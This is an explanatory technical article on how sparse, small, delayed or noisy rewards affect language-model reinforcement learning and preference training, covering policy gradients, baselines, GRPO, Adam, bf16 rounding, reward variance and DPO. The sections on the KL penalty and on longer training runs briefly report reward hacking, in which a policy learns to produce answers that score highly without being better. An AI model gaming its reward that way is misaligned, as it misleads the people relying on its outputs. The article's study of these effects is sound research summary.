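# Sparse and small reward signals in reinforcement learning and preference training

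## How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is trained to be more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers developed the method on control problems and games. Language-model developers later used it to turn programs that only continue a text into assistants that answer questions, and then to train models to work through long problems in mathematics and code. In preference training, the rewards come from judgements by people or another AI model about which of several outputs is better.

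Several calculations lie between a judgement and the change it makes in a model, and a reward can lose much of its information on the way. Some rewards carry little information to begin with. The word "sparse" often covers four different properties:

- A **rare** reward is one that few attempts earn, such as a pass on a proof that the model completes once in ten thousand tries.
- A **small** reward differs only slightly between a better output and a worse one, say 0.51 against 0.50.
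- A **delayed** reward arrives long after the action that earned it, like a test result at the end of three hundred steps of programming.
- A **noisy** reward varies for reasons unrelated to quality, as when two people grade the same answer differently.

A single reward can have all four properties at once.

### The policy and its expected reward

The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt, which is either an answer or, if the model is using tools as an agent, a full run.

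A reward function $R(x, y)$ gives each rollout a number. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, which is the average of $R$ over the training prompts and the answers the policy would sample for them. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the expected reward on a prompt is the policy's pass rate, its probability of answering that prompt correctly.

Classical problems often give rewards more frequently than language model training does. In Lambert's (2026) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, a controller balancing a pole on a moving cart earns a point for every time step that the pole stays up. A language model usually gets one score for a whole answer, even one that is two thousand tokens long. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) writes this as a reward of 0 for every token except the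 last, which earns $R(x, y)$. Training with so few rewards is workable because a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text and has some chance of a good answer on the first try, whereas a classical controller often begins with random behaviour.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

Nobody can list every possible answer and compute the expected reward exactly. Training samples some answers and estimates from them which way to move the weights. The formula behind the estimate is the policy gradient:

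$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over sampled prompts and answers, and $b$ is a reference level called the baseline. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of weight change that makes answer $y$ more probable. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero has no effect. Each update moves the weights a short step along the estimated gradient. The formula uses only the reward's value, not how it was produced, so the reward can come from either a person's opinion or a program's output.

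Subtracting a baseline looks as if it should change the answer. It does not, provided that $b$ does not depend on the particular answer sampled. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) has the proof in one line, which for whole answers reads

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

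The probabilities of all answers always sum to 1, so no change to the weights can make every answer more probable. Adding a constant to every reward pushes up every answer's probability, but these pushes cancel on average.

This holds only on average, because training works from samples. For example, suppose a policy has a single weight, equal to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and is correct a quarter of the time. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for an incorrect one. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the expected gradient is 0.1875, and single-sample estimates have a standard deviation of 0.32. A baseline of 0.25 leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the standard deviation to 0.22. Adding 10 to both rewards and removing the baseline also leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but raises the standard deviation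 to about 4.7, roughly 25 times the expected gradient. It would then take about 600 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient. A small difference between large rewards is therefore hard to detect without a baseline, which removes the part of the reward that all answers share.

In practice, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected gradient. Large training systems generate answers with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Engineers correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities, and they usually cap the ratio to keep it from becoming too large. Han and Hu show that the constant no longer cancels out when the ratio is capped.

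### Rewards from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds its reward function from human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe that others copied, which comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors, which gave them a model that could respond to instructions. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

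The team used those comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Its training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. The scores therefore have no natural zero, so the team shifted them to make the contractors' own answers average 0. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

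In the last step, the policy answers about 31,000 fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from it. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the reward of an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without it, training can lead the policy to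 produce text that scores highly but that nobody would prefer.

### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the approach much further in *DeepSeek-R1*, and they attribute the long chains of reasoning that their model developed to rewards based only on outcomes.

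A reward model returns a graded score for any answer, even to a question with no single right solution, but the score may be wrong. A check on a mathematical result has no such learned error, though it can pass an answer that isn't correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the only failure mode of verifiable rewards, but a check also fails when it returns 0 for every attempt. Training then gets no direction, even if each attempt came closer than the one before.

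Developers often combine verifiable rewards with reward models. According to Lambert, the final stage of the DeepSeek-R1 recipe uses verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. Lambert also notes that KL penalties have become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and that many reasoning projects turn them off.

### Two ways to set the baseline

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, for simulated robots and video games. PPO learns its baseline with a second network, the value function, which predicts the rollout's final reward from the text so far. Each token can then have its own advantage. In the simplest version, if an answer earns 1 and the value function predicted 0.2 near the beginning and 0.9 near the end, the early token gets an advantage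 of 0.8 and the late one 0.1. PPO also reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates. A safeguard called update clipping stops pushing a token once its probability has moved by more than a set ratio.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's update clipping but drops its value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, using 64 sampled answers per question, and notes that PPO's value network is typically about as large as the policy.

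GRPO replaced PPO in much language-model training because it is simpler to run and often does better when the value function is a poor predictor. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) describe two drawbacks of GRPO. It does not distinguish between the tokens of an answer, and training has to wait for the slowest answer in each group. They gave the value function extra information that the policy could not see, such as the reference solution, and it beat the group average in all three comparisons between the two. The evidence is limited to one model of four billion parameters, with two or three runs per setting, but it suggests that the choice of baseline is still open.

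### Eight answers to one prompt

Suppose the policy answers one prompt eight times, and a check finds two of the answers correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433.

| | Number of answers | Reward | Advantage (reward − mean) | Standardised advantage (divided by 0.433) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
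| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Incorrect | 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Each correct answer gets a push three times as strong as each incorrect one, in the opposite direction, and the eight advantages sum to zero. Division by the standard deviation multiplies all of them by 2.31 here; a group with a different mix of successes and failures would get a different multiplier. (Software that divides by seven rather than eight when it computes the variance arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.)

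*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that all correct answers in a group share one advantage and all incorrect answers share another. A careful derivation and a lucky guess therefore both get +0.75, and so does every token in them, including the tokens of a mistaken step that the answer later corrected.

The baseline of 0.25 is only an estimate from eight samples, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) develops this point. A policy with a true pass rate of 0.25 would get exactly two answers right out of eight only about 31% of the time. If the true rate were 0.4 and this group were unlucky, a correct answer's advantage should have been 0.6 instead of 0.75. A smaller flaw is that the group mean includes the answer being judged, which breaks the condition that the baseline be independent of that answer. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves that, before any division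 by the standard deviation, this shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ for a group of size $G$, which is 7/8 here. Comparing each answer with the mean of the other seven removes the shrinkage and gives advantages of +0.857 and −0.286. The flaw is harmless because the factor is the same for every answer, so a slightly larger step size has the same effect as removing the shrinkage.

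### From judgement to weight update

A full training system adds further steps around this calculation. Few systems use all of them, and the order varies, but a signal may pass through seven stages:

1. **Judgement.** A person, an AI model or a program assesses the output, and may overlook the difference that matters or contradict another judge.
2. **Score.** A reward model or a rule turns the judgement into a number, and a serious difference in quality can come out as a slight difference in score.
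3. **Clipping.** Reward clipping cuts scores off at fixed limits, after which two outputs beyond the same limit look identical to the training algorithm.
4. **Normalisation.** Rescaling gives the scores a standard mean and spread, and can magnify noise when the original spread was tiny.
5. **Combination.** The system adds rewards for different qualities into one total, where a reward that varies widely can drown out one that varies little.
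6. **Advantage.** Subtracting the baseline leaves exactly zero for every answer in a silent group, one whose rollouts all received the same reward.
7. **Weight update.** The optimiser changes the weights in proportion to the advantages, but update clipping or the KL penalty can halt the change while a useful behaviour is still improbable.

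## When a reward is small

The effect of a small reward, such as 0.01, depends on the rest of the training objective and on how the other answers score. There is even a good argument that the size of a reward cannot matter at all.

Suppose one training run gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another gives 0.01. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies every policy's expected reward by $c$, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The policy gradient is also multiplied by $c$, which changes its length but not its direction. The noise in sampled estimates of the gradient scales by the same factor, so the second run needs no more samples than the first to estimate that direction.

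The argument is valid, but it assumes that the objective contains no KL penalty and no other reward, that the optimiser responds the same way to large and small gradients, and that the arithmetic is exact. The simplest failure comes from a second reward. If a system adds the 0.01 for correctness to a style score that runs from 0 to 1, style will decide almost every comparison. A later section on adding rewards covers this problem. The effects of the penalty, the optimiser and the arithmetic are less obvious.

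### Size relative to the KL penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find the policy that maximises it, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting that into the objective leaves

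$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Under $\pi^*$, each answer's probability is its probability under the starting policy multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

The odds of answer $a$ over answer $b$ change by a factor of $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$. The table shows the result for $\beta = 0.05$ when the two answers start out equally likely.

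| Reward gap | Factor on the odds | Final share of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 1 | 485 million | almost 100% |

With a reward gap of 0.01, the policy still gives the worse answer 45% of the time at the optimum, and longer training will not change that. With a gap of 1, the penalty has little effect on the policy. Even if the better answer started out a million times less likely than the worse one, it would end up about 485 times more likely.

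Multiplying all rewards by 100 changes the optimal policy in the same way as dividing $\beta$ by 100, so a reward is only large or small relative to $\beta$. Without a penalty, the original argument applies again, and the optimal policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, however small the difference. The AI company MiniMax (2025) trained its M1 reasoning model without a penalty.

### What the optimiser does with a constant factor

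The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. Plain gradient descent moves each weight by $\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If every reward shrinks a hundredfold, every step shrinks by the same factor. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold restores the original steps exactly.

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and moves each weight by $\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon)$. The constant $\varepsilon$ is there to prevent division by something close to zero. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies $m$ by $c$ and $v$ by $c^2$, so the step becomes

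$$\eta\,\frac{c\,m}{c\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon} \;=\; \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon/c}.$$

The factor cancels except in the $\varepsilon$ term, so shrinking the rewards a hundredfold has the same effect as making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times larger. This is harmless as long as $\sqrt{v}$ is still much larger than the enlarged $\varepsilon$.

That condition can fail. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that in training with verifiable rewards, the values of $\sqrt{v}$ lay in a narrow, low range. Their standard deviation was about $2\times10^{-7}$, some 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, a weight with $\sqrt{v} = 2\times10^{-7}$ moves at 95% of full speed, and shrinking the rewards a hundredfold cuts that to 17%. If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, the same weight starts at 2% of full speed and falls to 0.02%, so Adam behaves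 almost like plain gradient descent. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) notes that $10^{-8}$ is the default in the PyTorch library, while some popular training code uses $10^{-5}$.

This problem also occurs in pretraining, which uses the same update formula. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), the gradients of a model with 4.8 billion parameters shrank to about the size of Adam's default $\varepsilon$, and lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the model. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) proposes a version of Adam without $\varepsilon$, so constant factors cancel completely.

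Plain gradient descent is sensitive to scale, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that it can do as well as AdamW, though only with a much larger learning rate. On Qwen3-8B with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, it averaged 70.0 across six benchmarks, compared with 69.5 for AdamW.

Reward scale was a problem in reinforcement learning before language models. DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots, trains a second network to predict future rewards, and researchers often multiplied the rewards by a constant such as 0.1 to get better results. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) varied this constant in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* and found that DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, when it was below 0.01. Other environments and constants showed no consistent pattern, and the effect changed when the team added layer normalisation, which rescales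 signals inside a network. A network that predicts rewards has to produce numbers on their scale, so these results probably apply more to PPO, which has a value network, than to GRPO, which has none.

### Updates that round to nothing

Language-model training often stores weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of that size rounds back to the old value. A thousand such additions should raise the weight by 0.001, but it stays the same because each addition is rounded away.

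For this reason, training systems usually keep a master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, whose values near 0.01 are about a billionth apart. Small updates accumulate in this copy. After about 30 updates of 0.000001 in the same direction, the master value passes the midpoint between two bf16 numbers, and the bf16 copy changes. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) warns that without a precise master copy, ordinary rounding can bias the accumulated updates.

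The master copy doesn't fully solve the problem in reinforcement learning, because the bf16 copy still generates the rollouts. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, measured the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a median weight of 0.025. The bf16 copy of a weight that size changes only after a total update of about 0.00006, roughly sixty times Adam's step at a typical learning rate of $10^{-6}$. After four optimiser steps, 98.84% of the bf16 weights still had their starting values. In FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps but a narrower range, the figure was 90.79%, and training reached the same reward in fewer iterations.

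With stochastic rounding, bf16 training matched the FP16 reward curves on models of 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters. This method rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, so a weight a tenth of the way to the next bf16 number rounds up a tenth of the time. Doubling the learning rate also closed the gap with FP16, but at high rewards the policy then moved about 1.5 times as far from its starting point. Ordinary rounding mainly slowed training, since the slower runs on competition mathematics usually caught up.

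Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, report greater harm from rounding. On Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4–0.5% of the weights in the rollout copy changed at each step, which left that copy 50 to 150 steps behind the master. In one test on 64 logic puzzles, a single update raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.84 when the rollout copy kept full precision, while the rounded copy stayed at 0.19 for three steps. A jump this large is probably unusual, because a full run with unbiased rounding took about 20 steps to reach 0.79. Across 25 matched pairs of runs, unbiased rounding finished more than a point ahead in 18 and behind in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. It did worse on a task about list functions, where the policy soon stopped writing out its reasoning, which the lag from ordinary rounding had prevented. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and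 several settings had only one run.

A small number of changed weights does not prove that a model learned little. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, plain gradient descent changed less than 0.5% of the weights and still performed about as well as AdamW.

Larger rewards would not move many stuck weights under Adam, because its steps depend mostly on the learning rate and on how consistent successive gradients are. The ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$, which scales each step, has a magnitude close to 1 when the gradients are consistent and close to 0 when they mostly cancel out. When rewards are noisy and contain only a slight preference, a weight moves back and forth with little net change, so it can take a long time to reach the next value bf16 can represent.

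### Reward variance

So far, every reward has shrunk by the same factor. A more serious problem arises when the rewards of the policy's likely answers lie close together, whatever their overall level. Reward variance measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy. The variance weights each answer by its probability. Suppose nearly all of a policy's answers score 0.5, and an excellent answer that scores 1 has a probability of one in ten thousand. The variance is only 0.000025, despite the gap of 0.5 between the scores. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. It is highest when the policy succeeds half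 the time and approaches zero when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

The variance limits the gradient. Using the average reward as the baseline in the policy gradient and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for one prompt,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\;\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}.$$

The second factor does not depend on the rewards. If the likely answers all score about the same, the gradient has to be small, even if a much better answer exists.

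A small gradient at the start need not mean slow training, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that it doesn't. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow fast. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by an amount $\gamma$. Then

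$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where the average runs over the training prompts and $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the policy before training. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. The bound applies to the reward used in training and also to the true quality that it stands in for.

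Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold. This is only a minimum, so training can still be slow when the variance is high. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent. Under those conditions, even shrinking all rewards by the same factor slows training, whereas Adam would mostly cancel this effect. In their experiments, Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on the same scale before comparing their variances.

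Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and quickly from one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly but gives one good answer a clearly higher score. They also proved that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy being trained, since different policies produce different answers. These proofs use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each complete answer.

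### A perfectly accurate reward model that taught slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's rankings, varying the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own answers rather than answers from a public dataset.

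A sixth reward model multiplied the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This left every ranking correct but almost erased the differences in reward on those prompts. Adam could not compensate, because all prompts train the same weights and the full-size rewards on the other half determined most of $v$, the running average of squared gradients that Adam uses to scale its updates.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
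|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, differences shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team then trained the policy with each reward, using RLOO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and three runs per reward. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers sampled for the same prompt, and does not divide by their standard deviation. The perfectly accurate model with a variance of 0.111 raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward.

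After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the increase in the true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on the dataset's. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the team designed to be both accurate and slow. The correlation between variance and the increase in the true reward was also weaker in the other experiments. It fell from 0.83 to 0.41 with the smaller Pythia-1B, to 0.39 when a different model supplied the true reward, and to 0.26 when the policy's earlier fine-tuning used the same data as the reward models. The correlation with the increase in the training reward stayed higher, between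 0.66 and 0.94. Variance therefore predicts how fast the training reward rises more reliably than it predicts whether the policy improves.

### Where the result applies

High variance is an advantage mainly in short runs. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. This is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce answers that score well without being better. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given true reward while staying closer to the starting policy.

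The team repeated part of the work with GRPO, using three policies of about a billion parameters and four publicly available reward models. For every policy, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was the least accurate on the policy's answers and never gave the largest gain in true reward. On Pythia-1B it raised the true reward by 0.080, while the model with the lowest variance raised it by 0.131. For one of the other policies, all four gains in true reward were too close to tell apart. These runs confirm that high variance cannot make up for poor accuracy. The team did not include the perfectly accurate model with shrunken reward differences, so the runs do not show whether a perfectly accurate model with low variance would raise the reward slowly under GRPO. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which would largely undo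 that particular shrinkage. A later section covers what else the division magnifies.

Best-of-N selection avoids the problem because it doesn't train the policy. It samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, even if its scores differ by only a millionth.

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying all the rewards by a constant during training did not change their results. This multiplies the variance by the square of the constant, but they point out that it magnifies the noise in the gradient estimates along with the signal. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead adjusts the rewards within each prompt to raise their variance before GRPO computes the advantages. The paper argues from Razin and colleagues' bound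 on minimum training time that this speeds up training, but lowering the minimum does not guarantee a faster run. Razin and colleagues suggest sampling more answers per prompt, which reduces the noise, or training the reward model to leave wider gaps between preferred and rejected answers.

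## What a preference comparison records and what it leaves out

A reward model can learn how far apart to score two answers only from the comparisons it is trained on. In most of these, a labeller saw two answers to the same prompt and picked one. The choice records which answer the labeller preferred, but not how much better it was, whether the labeller hesitated, or whether someone else would have picked the other answer.

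### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference between scores into a probability of choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

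$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(y_w) - r(y_l), \qquad -\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta} = 1 - \sigma(\Delta).$$

The push on the gap is therefore one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. It is 0.5 for a pair that the model cannot yet rank, 0.1 when the model gives the recorded choice a 90% probability, and 0.01 at 99%. Pairs whose recorded choice the model already predicts confidently have almost no further effect.

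If a labeller records the wrong choice for that last pair, the push is 0.99 in the wrong direction, 99 times as strong as the push from a correct label.

### A preference of 52 to 48

Solving the model for the gap gives $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of labellers who prefer A. The implied gap is 2.2 if 90% prefer A and 0.08 if 52% do.

Suppose labelers prefer one of two answers 52% of the time, but we don't know which one. If $p$ is the preferred answer's share, one label provides $1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits of information about which answer that is. This is about 0.001 bits at 52% and 0.53 bits at 90%, some 460 times as much. With $n$ labels, the standard error of a share near one half is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 2,500 labels for 52% to be two standard errors from 50%.

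Even with 2,500 labels, the observed share would fall short of that mark about half the time. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a preference requires $2.63/\delta^2$ labels, where $\delta$ is the distance of the true share from one half. A 52% share would require about 6,600. Lee studies comparisons between whole models, where slight preferences are common. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, people vote between two models' answers. Among model pairs with at least 200 judgments there, 17.6% had a share within 10 percentage points of even. On a similar platform for code, the figure was 41%.

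Random labelling errors make every preference look weaker. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, a 90% share appears as 74%, and the implied reward gap falls from 2.2 to 1.0. A 52% share appears as 51.2%, and the number of labels needed to distinguish it from an even split rises from 2,500 to about 6,900.

A reward model can pool labels from many different pairs, so it doesn't need thousands of labels for each pair. If a certain kind of politeness wins 52% of the time, each label pushes the score gap by 0.5 in one direction or the other, and the average push is 0.02 in favour of politeness. These pushes add up only if the model represents that politeness the same way across pairs. If it memorises each pair instead, a single label can increase that pair's gap without limit, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

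### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives each answer's reward as $\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. DPO puts the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and inserts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. Both answers share the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z$ cancels:

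$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

If the true share $p$ is known exactly, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to explain the effect of ties. If the answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.05, a true preference of 52% leads to a policy that favours A by 83 to 17. A slight preference can therefore change a policy considerably, but it is difficult to measure.

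### Strength

Correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice may both win nearly every comparison, and Bradley–Terry then gives them similar reward gaps. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from choices alone. In their proof, each of two models is better on one of two prompts. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another about the second, but both would label every pair of responses identically. Any algorithm therefore returns the same model to both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

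As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, which took roughly 6–10% longer than plain choices. They also changed DPO to fit the reward gap to the stated amount. In one test, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say directly which model they preferred. Selecting a model from the payment labels gave the preferred one 90% of the time, compared with 83% for plain choices.

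In full training, the share of held-out pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer rose only from 51.1% to 51.6%. When pairs were weighted by stated payment, the share rose from 52.8% to 56.7%. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. The payment labels mostly changed which pairs the model got right, as intended.

Grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" are cheaper to collect. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to use them:

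| Method | Change to the loss | Typical settings, from strongest grade to weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (Llama 2) | Subtract a margin from the gap | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling (HelpSteer2) | Multiply the loss by a weight | 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | Treat the grade as a probability of preference | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

With a margin of 3, a pair whose reward gap is already 1 still gets a gradient of magnitude 0.88, compared with 0.27 under the ordinary loss. Soft labels also limit the gap. Training on a label of 0.65 widens the gap only up to 0.62 and narrows it if it is larger, while the ordinary and margin losses let the gap grow indefinitely even when the preference is slight.

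Afsharrad and colleagues object that people pick these numbers by intuition, with no model of how labellers choose a grade. They instead divide the range of possible gaps into bands, one for each grade, and learn the boundaries together with the rewards. Their models predicted the grade of held-out pairs to within one level about 85% of the time. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses equally spaced margins by default. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces a fixed scale of grades with judgements about which of two preferences is stronger.

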